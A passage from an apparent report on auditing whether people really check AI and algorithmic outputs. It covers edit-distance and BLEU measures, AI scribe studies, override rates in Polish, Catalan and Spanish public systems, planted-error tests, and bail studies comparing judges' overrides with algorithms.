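| Diff operations | 2 | 10 |
| Edit distance in words | 1 | 6 |
| Translation edit rate | 14% | 86% |
| BLEU (1 means identical) | 0.49 | 0 |
| Meaning | Reversed | Unchanged |

The gap widens in longer documents. If the official changes "cannot" to "can" in a 300-word letter and alters nothing else, the edit distance is still 1, but the edit rate falls to a third of one percent and BLEU rises to about 0.99. A supervisor who sorted letters by percentage changed would find this one near the bottom, alongside letters where only a comma was corrected.

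Papineni reports a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU scores and human ratings of Chinese-to-English translations. But in those tests, professional translators wrote the reference versions independently. In a decision log, the official makes the final version by editing the draft, so a high score may mean that the draft was good or that the official barely read it.

The editor's habits also affect the score. Snover and colleagues coached people to correct machine translations with as few changes as possible. The machine's edit rate was 33.5 percent when measured against these corrections, and 49.6 percent when measured against the closest of four independent translations. Benefits officials aren't coached to keep their changes small, so a high edit rate may mean that the draft was poor or that the official prefers their own phrasing. The coached editors also missed some errors. A second group,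 who checked the corrections without seeing the machine's output, changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average, mostly to fix slips such as wrong verb endings.

### Percentages from real clinics

Much of the evidence on how people edit AI drafts comes from medicine, where software called an AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in California in 2024. The 31 physicians who volunteered used the scribe for 7,545 notes. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply its edit figure for only 960 individual notes. Nearly all of these came from family practice and internal medicine, and none came from dermatology, obstetrics or endocrinology.

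In those 960 notes, physicians changed a median of 9.0 percent of the words and left 143 notes (14.9 percent) unchanged. The averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9 percent to 69.3 percent. Because physicians varied so much, the overall median describes few of them, and an auditor would do better to look at each physician separately.

The vendor divides the number of words added, substituted or deleted by the number of words in the finished note. Taylor and colleagues describe the result as the share of AI-generated words that physicians changed, but the finished note also contains words that the physician added. If a physician adds 200 words to a 200-word draft without changing any of the original, the formula gives 50 percent. If a physician cuts a 400-word draft to 100 words, it gives 300 percent.

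Counting additions and deletions separately avoids much of this confusion. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 drafts and deleted only 2,274 of the 44,589 words the software had written. They were mostly filling gaps, which a combined percentage would not show. The published totals don't quite add up, though. The drafts plus the additions minus the deletions come to 60,455 words, but the submitted notes contained 54,140, so some deletions probably went uncounted. An agency that keeps both versions can run this check on its own figures.

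The UC Davis pilot also suggests that heavy editing does not always mean a draft was bad. Physicians separately rated 356 drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18 percent and invented content in 11.5 percent, and judged that 19 drafts (5.3 percent) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The three ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated. Yet in the 21 notes from their specialty that had edit data, the median change was 34.4 percent, about four times the figure for family practice. The samples are small and may not overlap, but these specialists apparently rewrote a lot of text they considered free of errors.

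Errors that go unedited are more worrying. If a draft omits a patient's weight loss and the physician doesn't notice, the note counts as zero percent changed. Taylor and colleagues had not yet matched the error ratings with the edit figures, so nobody can tell whether the 143 unedited notes were accurate or unread. The physicians also rated drafts from their own visits, and no independent reviewer checked the finished notes against a recording.

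The percentage of words changed can still warn of a problem. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes over time, because a shift may mean that physicians have become less vigilant. If one physician's average falls from 20 percent to 2 percent in a month, someone should find out why, though the model might simply have improved. Percentages have to be compared between similar texts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians differed far more in how they edited the patient's history than in how they edited physical examinations. It also found that 28 clinicians, 13.5 percent of the total, changed so much that they were probably restructuring whole drafts. However, a percentage is a poor target. If an organisation required a minimum amount of editing, as may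 happen with police reports, people could meet the requirement by rewording sentences that were already correct.

### What a cut-off leaves out

Researchers sometimes choose a threshold and count everything beyond it as a real edit, rather than reporting a percentage. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, a study of an Indian hotline where counsellors message people in crisis over WhatsApp. A counsellor can ask an AI copilot for a draft reply, then send it, edit it or reject it. Between March and October 2025, 108 counsellors who used the copilot sent 94,209 messages. The researchers excluded rejected suggestions and every message whose BLEU score against the draft was above 0.9, and treated the remaining 27,778 messages as substantially edited.

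The 70.5 percent that the paper puts beside the messages without substantial edits covers everything the researchers set aside, including rejected suggestions, because the 27,778 they kept are 29.5 percent of 94,209. It looks like an acceptance rate, but it combines counsellors who discarded the draft with those who sent it unchanged. Calculating the true acceptance rate would require a separate count of rejections.

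Medical data can similarly omit drafts that were rejected entirely. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) started with 98,311 pairs of draft and finished note sections and kept 62,811. It excluded pairs in which the clinician's text was empty or no specialty was recorded. An empty section may well mean that the clinician rejected the whole draft.

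Pham and colleagues chose a BLEU cutoff of 0.9 after reading examples, and found that pairs above it typically differed only in punctuation or minor wording. The cutoff seems sensible for studying style but is risky for safety, because replacing one word in the middle of a 30-word message leaves a BLEU of about 0.91 by the standard formula. If a counsellor changed "can" to "cannot" in such a message about medication, it would count as having no substantial edits.

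The researchers had a language model label the type of edit in the 27,778 messages above the threshold of change, and they checked a random sample by hand. Counsellors had removed a question in 55.0 percent of these messages, removed an expression of empathy in 33.5 percent and added one in 7.5 percent. The labels are much more informative than the BLEU scores, which averaged about 0.5 for nearly every type of edit, but they don't show whether the counsellor was right. Some counsellors said they removed early questions to let the client lead the conversation, but a deleted question might also have been a check on whether the client was safe. The study did not measure how clients fared.

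### Coding edits by content

In coding by content, people read each change and record what it was about. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined this with a diff in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a study at the University of California, Irvine. They ran a word-level Myers diff on 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, drafted by two vendors' systems, and found 1,804 operations (855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions). They then grouped these into 713 edit units, each containing the whole sentences around a change, so that coders could understand the change.

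Eight coders applied 11 codes, and a unit could have more than one. Orders and tests came up in 40.0 percent of units, symptoms in 30.3 percent, medication in 27.3 percent and diagnoses in 25.9 percent. Changes in how certain the note sounded, such as "due to" becoming "likely due to", came up in only 4.1 percent. In one codebook example, "one pump" of an epilepsy drug becomes "500 mg", which is coded as a medication edit even though the change would be trivial by word count.

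Coding brings in human judgement, and the coders did not always agree. The study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.568, which the researchers call moderate. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each mark 40 percent of units as involving orders, they would agree on 52 percent by chance alone. If they actually agree on 79 percent, kappa is 0.27 divided by 0.48, or about 0.56. The coders at Irvine settled their disagreements by discussion. An agency that gave each letter to a single coder would not have this correction, so small differences between its offices could easily come from the coders.

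The sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study can't show how often they left a draft unchanged. The researchers also didn't check whether the original drafts, the edits or the finished notes were correct, and they had no audio from the visits. If the official in the walking example changed "cannot" to "can", an auditor could use the code "mobility" to find the sentence, but would need the medical evidence to determine which word was right.

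The codes don't give the reason for a change either. For a companion study, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians. Twenty-five mentioned editing to satisfy billing, coding or legal requirements. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out, as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. Another clinician might make the same edit out of real doubt, and the diff and the code would be identical. This is a good argument for a field where clinicians state their reason, though they may be reluctant to enter "legal protection" in a permanent record.

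A benefits agency could use fewer codes than a hospital. It might use six: outcome, facts that affect entitlement, amounts and dates, appeal rights, certainty, and wording. Changing "cannot" to "can" would be coded as facts, and the reworded sentence as wording. CHAP's preserved-intent flag is a rougher version of this coding, with the reviewer as the only coder. Software could also find every edit that changes a number, a date or a negative such as "not", and send those edits to a person first. This would catch the one-word reversal in the 300-word letter, but it would also raise some false alarms.

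The number of edits depends on what the agency counts as one edit. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) defines an atomic edit as the smallest change that comes from a single intention. If an official corrects "he" to "she" in nine places, the diff lists nine replacements, but they make up one atomic edit. Jeong and colleagues, who work at or interned with the scribe company Abridge AI, used a language model to split the edits in clinical notes from 30,000 visits into atomic edits. They estimate that more than 45 percent of the edited notes contain at least one change that was not supported by the inputs to the model that drafted the note, such as adding a recent lab result that only the clinician had seen.

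Such changes are not necessarily mistakes, and they do not mean the model made one. To recognise them, an auditor has to compare the edit with the input snapshot as well as with the draft. The override on claim DB-20417 is one example, because the model did not have the physiotherapist's letter. Running the model after the day's post had been scanned might help it with the next claim, but retraining it on that override would not.

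## Does the log show that a person really checked the output?

When an official accepts a model's draft unchanged, the log contains two identical texts, a name and timestamps. An official who spent twenty minutes on the medical evidence can leave the same entry as one who opened the case, took a twenty-minute phone call and clicked "confirm". Any measure of how much the text changed is zero in both cases. To tell them apart, an agency needs other evidence, some of which it has to produce itself through deliberate tests.

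### What an unchanged output may mean

Suppose official 218 accepts a recommendation to refuse a claim. The official may have read the file, formed a view and then found that the recommendation matched it, as the agency hopes. Or the official may have read the file with the red banner already on the screen and given more weight to the evidence for refusal because of it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The official may also never have opened the file, or may have thought the refusal was wrong but let it stand because changing it would have meant a written explanation and an awkward talk with a supervisor.

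Anchoring is especially hard to detect because the official did do the work. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe a relevant experiment in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In 2021, 292 students at the Swiss university ETH predicted how well other people had done on a maths test, using short profiles and a recommended estimate. The estimate came from either a statistical model or other people, and the researchers chose the two sets to be almost identical. When students could adjust the estimate, they were less likely to change the model's. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, whatever the source, so an auditor who assumed that the untouched estimates were more reliable would have concluded the opposite of the truth. However, a benefits official with a doctor's report is better placed than the students, who had little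 to check an estimate against.

An agency can measure how showing the output affects decisions by hiding it at first in a random sample of claims. Officials record their own decision on each of these claims before they see the model's. Suppose their decisions match the model's in 78 percent of the sampled claims, but they accept its recommendation in 96 percent of ordinary ones. The 18-point gap is an estimate of how often officials accept a recommendation they would not have reached on their own. It doesn't show whether they were anchored by the output, didn't read the file, or disagreed without saying so. The sampled claims also take longer to decide.

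### The most that staff can have caught

One firm conclusion does follow from simple counts. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 60 of them are wrong, and staff change 20. Each change can correct at most one wrong recommendation, so staff caught at most 20 of the 60 errors, or a third, even if every change was right. At least 40 errors took effect. In general,

share of errors caught ≤ C ÷ E

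where C is the number of recommendations that staff changed and E is the number that were wrong.

The true share may be much lower. Suppose the only outcomes are award and refusal, and all 20 changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Then staff caught no errors, and the final decisions contain 80. The counts are consistent with totals from 40 to 80 errors, so they don't show whether the changes improved the decisions.

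The calculation works only if someone has counted the errors independently of what staff changed. An agency that treats the overridden recommendations as its list of errors will conclude that staff caught all of them. A better method is to have specialists decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the first result. The sample has to be fairly large. If the specialists recheck 100 of the 1,000 claims and find 6 errors, the best estimate for the whole set is 60, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 126. The maximum share of errors that staff could have caught is then between 16 and 91 percent.

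When staff change more recommendations than the model got wrong, the number of changes doesn't limit how many errors they could have caught. With 100 changes and 60 errors, staff could have caught anywhere from none of the errors to all 60.

### Poland's job centres

Published acceptance rates from public systems are nearly always high, but most come without an error count. In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks could accept or override the profile. Early statistics indicated that they overrode it in just under 1 percent of cases, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. Later research found a rate below 4 percent. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

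Clerks probably didn't agree with the software 99 times out of 100. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. A clerk can think a tool useless and still agree with most of its results, but AlgorithmWatch gives other reasons for the low rate of overrides. Clerks mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

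Clerks entered 16 of the 24 answers behind each profile themselves, matching what people told them to fixed options. Some also disagreed indirectly, by sometimes choosing answers that would produce the profile they wanted. A log that starts with the profile would record each of these cases as an acceptance.

The difference between the two published rates matters because it changes how many errors the clerks could have caught. If 5 percent of profiles were wrong, clerks who changed fewer than 1 percent caught less than a fifth of the errors, while clerks who changed 4 percent could have caught four-fifths. Nobody can say which share is closer to the truth, because there was no independent standard for a correct profile. The ministry had first tuned the formula to put about 60 percent of people in the middle profile and 20 percent in each of the others, without a statistical analysis of what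 those people needed.

A national acceptance rate also combines offices that used the tool very differently. According to AlgorithmWatch, its output effectively determined the decision in many areas, while in others it was one part of a wider assessment. *How Context Matters* identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as the influences on how Polish caseworkers oversaw the tool. An auditor would therefore do well to calculate acceptance rates for each office before blaming individual clerks.

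### Catalonia's prisons

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend, harm themselves, be violent in prison or break the terms of their leave. Staff interview the inmate and enter risk factors, and about a hundred "validators" then decide whether the resulting risk level is right. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that validators agree with the system in "95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

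The magazine Telos gives a more exact figure from the newspaper La Vanguardia. Since 2009, prison professionals had contradicted the algorithm in 3.2 percent of 89,638 uses, or about 2,870 times. That fits what Camps said, but the number of uses is hard to reconcile with Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm. The audit drew on 174,874 ordinary assessments from 2010 to 2021, excluding those made when inmates left prison. If staff made only 2,870 changes across all of those assessments, the rate would be 1.6 percent. The newspaper may have counted only one type of assessment, or counted assessments in some other way.

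Dribia Data Research also compared the algorithm's ratings with what inmates later did, so the upper limit can be applied to real figures. In this table, a rating is wrong if the algorithm rated someone high risk who did not later do what was predicted, or gave a lower rating to someone who did. The last column assumes that staff changed 32 ratings in every 1,000.

| Predicted outcome and type of assessment | Wrong ratings per 1,000 | Most that staff can have caught |
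|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending, short assessment | about 338 | 9 percent |
| Violent reoffending, full assessment | about 141 | 23 percent |
| Self-harm, short assessment | about 26 | No limit |

These estimates are rough because the 3.2 percent covers all kinds of risk, and staff may have changed some kinds more often than others. The calculation also applies each outcome's overall frequency to a single type of assessment.

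A bigger difficulty is that even a careful reviewer can't catch every wrong prediction. If an inmate with a job, a home and a clean prison record reoffends after a quarrel that nobody could have foreseen, the validator who left the "low" rating alone was not careless. A low limit is a stronger sign of poor checking for benefit claims, because the evidence is already in the file.

### Spain's domestic violence system

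Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack the same woman again. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* explains that the system uses 35 questions to assign one of five risk levels, from "negligible" to "extreme". The article cites a 2014 study in which officers accepted the assigned level 95 percent of the time.

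People still quote that figure widely, but it is twelve years old. Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy reported in *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics of the VioGén-2* (2025) that a new version of the system came into use in October 2024 and that a new police protocol was due to take effect on July 1, 2025. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there were no good answers on how police use the tool or how it informs their decisions.

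The 95 percent may also include cases in which the officer disagreed with the score. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), officers could raise the score by hand if they believed the risk was higher. If they could not lower it, an officer who thought a score was too high had no way to record that, and the case counted as an acceptance.

Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from the same 95 percent that the system, in effect, decides what protection women receive. The number alone can't establish this, because officers would also leave a score alone if they had checked it and agreed. But 95 percent is more agreement than one would expect from two independent judges. If a model and an officer are each right in 85 percent of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in

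0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

or about 75 percent of cases. To agree in 95 percent, each would have to be right about 97 percent of the time. In practice their mistakes are related, since the officer fills in the questionnaire and both rely on what the woman said, so some extra agreement is natural. The rate is a good reason to investigate, and no more than that.

Some women were harmed again or killed after police accepted their scores. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a republished New York Times investigation, reports that about 14 percent of women whom the system rated at low risk said they had been harmed again. A judicial review of the killings of 98 women whom the system had assessed found that 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk. Police are trained to overrule the system. An investigator would want to know whether the officer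 in each of those 55 cases had weighed the score and agreed with it, which an overall acceptance rate can't show.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that the tool uses rules that include or exclude certain conditions and then recommend which immigration action an official could consider next. The Guardian reported in 2024, based on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials had to write an explanation when they rejected a recommendation but not when they accepted one. Poland's profiling software also required an explanation only for rejections.

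There are good reasons to require an explanation only for overrides: they are rarer than acceptances, and a supervisor needs to know if an official is ignoring the rules or favouring someone. But this makes overriding a recommendation slower than accepting it. Suppose an official handles 40 recommendations in a day and doubts six of them. If each explanation takes five minutes, overriding all six takes half an hour. An official who is behind schedule may override the two clearest cases and accept the other four.

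An auditor who reads the resulting log will think staff agree with the model more than they do, because it contains only two overrides. The auditor will also think the official's doubts were better founded than they were, because the official recorded only the clearest disagreements. The log doesn't explain any of the 38 acceptances, although any file the official didn't read would be among them.

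Fear of blame may also discourage officials from contradicting the software. Martínez Cristóbal (2026) argues in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* that an official who contradicts the software must justify the decision alone and takes the blame if it goes badly, while an error made by following the software is seen as a fault in the protocol. The argument draws on law and sociology and offers no new data on officials, but it fits what AlgorithmWatch reported about clerks in Poland.

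If officials had to give a reason every time they accepted the model's output, they would probably just write "agree". A more useful check would be to pick a few acceptances at random and ask the official to name one fact in the file that supports the outcome but does not appear in the model's draft. An official who has read the file can do this in a sentence.

### What viewing times can prove

The US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments the company accepted for that diagnosis. When they did not match, a company doctor signed off the denial. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

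Most adults read about four words a second, so in 1.2 seconds a doctor could read about five words, not a patient's records. But 1.2 seconds is an average, and a doctor who thinks for a minute and then approves a batch of 50 claims with one click also averages 1.2 seconds per claim. That doctor might have checked that the rule behind the batch was sound. This would be a real check of the rule, but it wouldn't help a patient with an unusual reason for the test.

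A viewing time, such as the eleven minutes on claim DB-20417, limits how much someone can have read in that session, but they may have read nothing. A very short time is therefore better evidence that the official didn't check the output than a long time is that they did. Even with a short time, the official may have read the file on paper the day before or discussed the case in a meeting. Recording which documents the official opened, and how far they scrolled, would help confirm or rule out some of these explanations.

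Review times are more informative when compared with other times. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. If a clinic's doctors typically confirm similar notes in fifteen seconds, the clinic should find out why. An agency can also compare its own cases with one another. If officials confirm two-page files and thirty-page files in the same forty seconds, they are probably not reading the long ones.

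### Drug alerts and the reason field

The earlier examples involved people accepting output carelessly, but the careless response to a drug alert is often to override it. Prescribing software warns a doctor when, for example, a patient is allergic to a drug or the dose is too high for someone with failing kidneys. The warning is the model output, and a doctor who prescribes the drug anyway overrides it. Doctors see so many of these warnings that dismissing them can become a habit.

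Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, studied 157,483 alerts and found that prescribers overrode 52.6 percent of them. The researchers then reviewed a sample of the overrides against patients' charts and judged 53 percent appropriate. Prescribers overrode kidney and allergy alerts at similar rates (78 and 77 percent), but the reviewers judged only 12 percent of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92 percent of the allergy overrides. These systems were simpler than today's AI, but the comparison is a strong reason not to judge any override rate without looking at the cases.

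A reason field ought to help here, since doctors can say why they went ahead. Many systems offer a menu of reasons, and a hurried doctor can choose whichever comes first. An auditor can test some of the reasons against the patient's later records:

- "Will monitor kidney function" should be followed by a blood test.
- "Patient has taken this before" should have an earlier prescription behind it.
- "Benefit outweighs risk" leads to nothing that anyone could look up.

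If doctors chose the first reason 100 times but ordered the test in only 40 of those cases, the reason often didn't match what they did. A mismatch doesn't prove that a doctor lied, because some may have meant to order the test and forgotten. Doctors may also have ordered the test as a matter of routine, so a match isn't proof of careful thought. A hospital that wants reasons it can check should leave the third one off its menu or require the doctor to state the benefit.

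An auditor can check the reason recorded on claim DB-20417, the late letter from the physiotherapist, against the rest of the entry. "Refusal seemed harsh" might have been just as honest, but an auditor could not have checked it.

### Planting errors on purpose

The most direct way to find out whether people check a model's output is to plant a known mistake in it and see what they do. Airports have long tested security screeners this way, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. In a benefits office, the system might change "cannot walk 50 metres" to "can walk 50 metres" in one of every hundred draft letters. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that officials correct.

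Planting mistakes in the output lets the agency estimate how often people notice a given kind of mistake, rather than only set an upper limit. The agency doesn't need to count the model's own errors, because it knows where it put the planted ones.

In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025), twenty practising primary care physicians answered simulated patient messages with the help of AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one dealt with all four. They sent 35 to 45 percent of the flawed drafts unedited.

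If physicians missed about 66 percent of the errors but sent at most 45 percent of the flawed drafts unchanged, then they edited at least a fifth of the flawed drafts without fixing the error. They may have added a greeting or softened a phrase. A changed output therefore doesn't prove that someone checked it either, and an auditor who counted every edited message as reviewed would overcount the reviews. The study was small, and the physicians were answering invented patients, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful.

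People can do much better than this. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. Some of the difference may be because garbled words in a transcript tend to be easier to notice than wrong advice in a fluent reply. O'Kane and colleagues also warn that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In the studies they reviewed, software omitted 3.45 percent of the sentences in transcripts and invented 1.47 percent of the sentences in its notes.

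The result therefore depends largely on which errors the agency plants. If it plants only misspelt names, officials will catch most of them and the agency will learn little. Obvious absurdities, such as those Axon can insert into draft police reports, test whether someone looked at the text, but an officer could remove them without checking any facts. A useful set for the benefits office would include reversed findings, wrong amounts and missing evidence, in roughly the same proportions as in the model's own mistakes.

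The test also needs enough planted errors. If an official catches 12 of 20, the catch rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 percent, which is too wide to rank officials against each other. If a whole office catches 120 of 200, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 53 to 67 percent.

A planted error must never reach a claimant. The system must hold the letter after the official confirms it, restore the correct text, and return the case to the official if the original decision depended on the error. The log should keep the model's output and the planted version as separate entries, and mark the second as a test. Otherwise an auditor who opens the case later will blame the model for a mistake that the agency inserted.

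The agency should then compare the share of planted errors that staff catch with the largest share they could have caught in ordinary cases. In the earlier example, staff changed 20 recommendations when 60 were wrong, so they caught at most a third of the errors. If the same staff catch 60 percent of planted errors, the planted errors are probably easier to spot than the model's own, or staff have learned to recognise a test.

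## Do human changes make the decisions better?

An official who catches 60 percent of planted errors may still do more harm than good by overturning correct outputs, which the test doesn't measure. To find out whether human changes improve decisions, an auditor has to count both the errors that people remove and the errors they add.

### Good and bad overrides

An output is either right or wrong, and the official either accepts or overrides it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) uses these four combinations to separate how often people follow a model from how good the decisions are. In an invented example, a model recommends award or refusal on 1,000 benefit claims and gets 900 right. Officials override 80 recommendations, 50 of which were wrong.

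| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Recommendation wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

With only two possible outcomes, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives a right decision, and overriding a right one always gives a wrong decision. The final decisions are therefore right in 870 + 50 = 920 cases. Officials caught half of the model's 100 errors, added 30 of their own, and raised accuracy from 90 to 92 percent. In general,

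final accuracy = model accuracy + (good overrides − bad overrides) ÷ all outputs

so overriding helps only while more than half of the overrides hit wrong outputs.

Overriding only the wrong recommendations is hard when most are right. Officials who overrode 80 recommendations at random would correct only 8 errors on average, and accuracy would fall to 83.6 percent. The task gets harder as the model improves. If the agency bought a model that was right 990 times in 1,000 and officials still overrode 80 recommendations, they would correct at most 10 errors and add at least 70. An agency that installs a better model should expect its override rate to fall, and should find out why if it doesn't.

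Two offices can reach the same accuracy in different ways. If a second office overrides only 20 recommendations, all of them wrong, it also reaches 92 percent. Its 80 remaining errors all come from the model, while the first office has 50 from the model and 30 from its officials. The second office needs to check more claims, and the first needs to be more careful about which recommendations it overturns. Schoeffer and colleagues warn against judging a new feature, such as an explanation beside each recommendation, by accuracy alone. The feature might raise accuracy only by leading people to accept more of a good model's recommendations.

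The formula doesn't work for amounts, because an official can replace a wrong amount with a worse one. For example, the model might set a weekly payment at £80 when the right amount is £95, and the official might change it to £60. The auditor therefore has to compare both amounts with the right one. The formula also gives a wrongful refusal the same weight as a wrongful award, though an agency may well regard the refusal as more serious.

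### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

To fill in the table, someone has to know which outputs were right. Specialists can recheck a benefit claim because the evidence is in the file. To check a prediction, they have to wait for the outcome, and the decision often determines whether anyone can observe it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant beforehand.

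In bail cases, the problem hides mistakes in one kind of override. If a judge releases a defendant the model recommended detaining, a mistake shows up in the arrest records, but no later record can prove a judge wrong for detaining someone the model recommended releasing.

Looking only at released defendants can make a model seem better or worse than it was, because the judge chooses who is released. For example, a model might rate 100 people as low risk when 20 of them are dangerous. If the judge detains those 20, the other 80 will behave well and the model will look better than it was. If the judge detains 20 harmless people instead, the model will look worse, because all 20 dangerous people will be among the 80 released.

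Filling the gap with assumptions doesn't work either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. As a check, the researchers assumed first that no detained defendant would have offended or missed court if released, and then that every one would have. Depending on the assumption, from 0 to 98 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

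Child protection agencies face the same difficulty, because they rarely learn what they would have found in a case they chose not to investigate. So do employers, who can't observe how rejected applicants would have performed. Choosing an outcome that is recorded regardless of the decision sometimes helps. For instance, a hospital that treats an injured child records the injury whether or not a social worker visited the family.

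### What the person would have decided alone

The log also doesn't record what the official would have decided without the model, so the overrides can't show whether the model improves officials' decisions. In the invented case, the officials and the model together were right 92 percent of the time. If the officials alone would have been right 94 percent of the time, the agency would make better decisions without the model, even though the overrides improved on the model's output.

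One remedy is the test described earlier, in which officials decide a random sample of claims before they see the model's output. The log then holds the official's first decision, the model's output and the final decision, so an auditor can see who changed their mind and whether they were right to. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their own first guess and give the model's advice too little weight. They also note that many workplaces have no such step, so a test that includes it measures a somewhat different process.

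Another remedy is to show the output in a random share of cases and compare the results with those of the other cases. Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed such an experiment, which used a risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial. Seeing the recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, made the decisions less accurate.

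A trial measures the tool as it was set up at the time. In simulations based on bail data, *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) found that lowering the score at which the tool recommends detention reduced the measured effect on judges' decisions, and that changing the tool's accuracy also altered that effect. An agency that changes its cut-off or replaces its model can't assume that an earlier trial still applies, which is another reason to record the cut-off and the model version in the log.

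A third remedy, which needs no experiment, is to compare officials whose cases are assigned more or less by chance, as a rota may do. Each official then gets a similar mix of cases, so differences in their results reflect the officials rather than the cases. This approach needs many cases per official, and it fails if managers give the difficult cases to their best officials.

### Where overriding made decisions worse

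Angelova and colleagues used the rota method in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The city's algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended detention when the arrest score was 6. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. Overall, they overrode 18 percent.

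A judge may override the algorithm because the judge prefers to release more people, which is not a prediction error. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For example, a hypothetical judge might release 850 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 153, or 18 percent, offend or miss court. If the rate would have been 14 percent among the 850 defendants with the lowest scores, the judge's discretion has raised it by 4 percentage points.

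The judge detained some of those 850, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. The researchers estimated this from the other judges' cases. The rota assigned cases nearly at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score. For that group, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, drew a line through the points, and read off the misconduct rate at 100 percent release. They repeated this for a range of scores.

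By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Averaged over all cases, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but this figure is much less certain (the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 41 to 97 percent). These figures come from the 2023 working paper, and the abstract of the journal version gives the same 90 and 10 percent.

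The result depends on drawing the line correctly. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse. Judges may also care more about violence than about missed hearings. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse. The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who released a defendant for a humane reason unrelated to that risk would count as less accurate.

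This study is hard to reconcile with the trial that Ben-Michael and Greiner analysed, where the algorithm did worse than the judge. The two studies used different tools and measured accuracy differently, so a result from one court may not apply in another.

Hiring managers who often overruled a test also had worse results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that used an online test to help fill low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire anyone they liked. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people.

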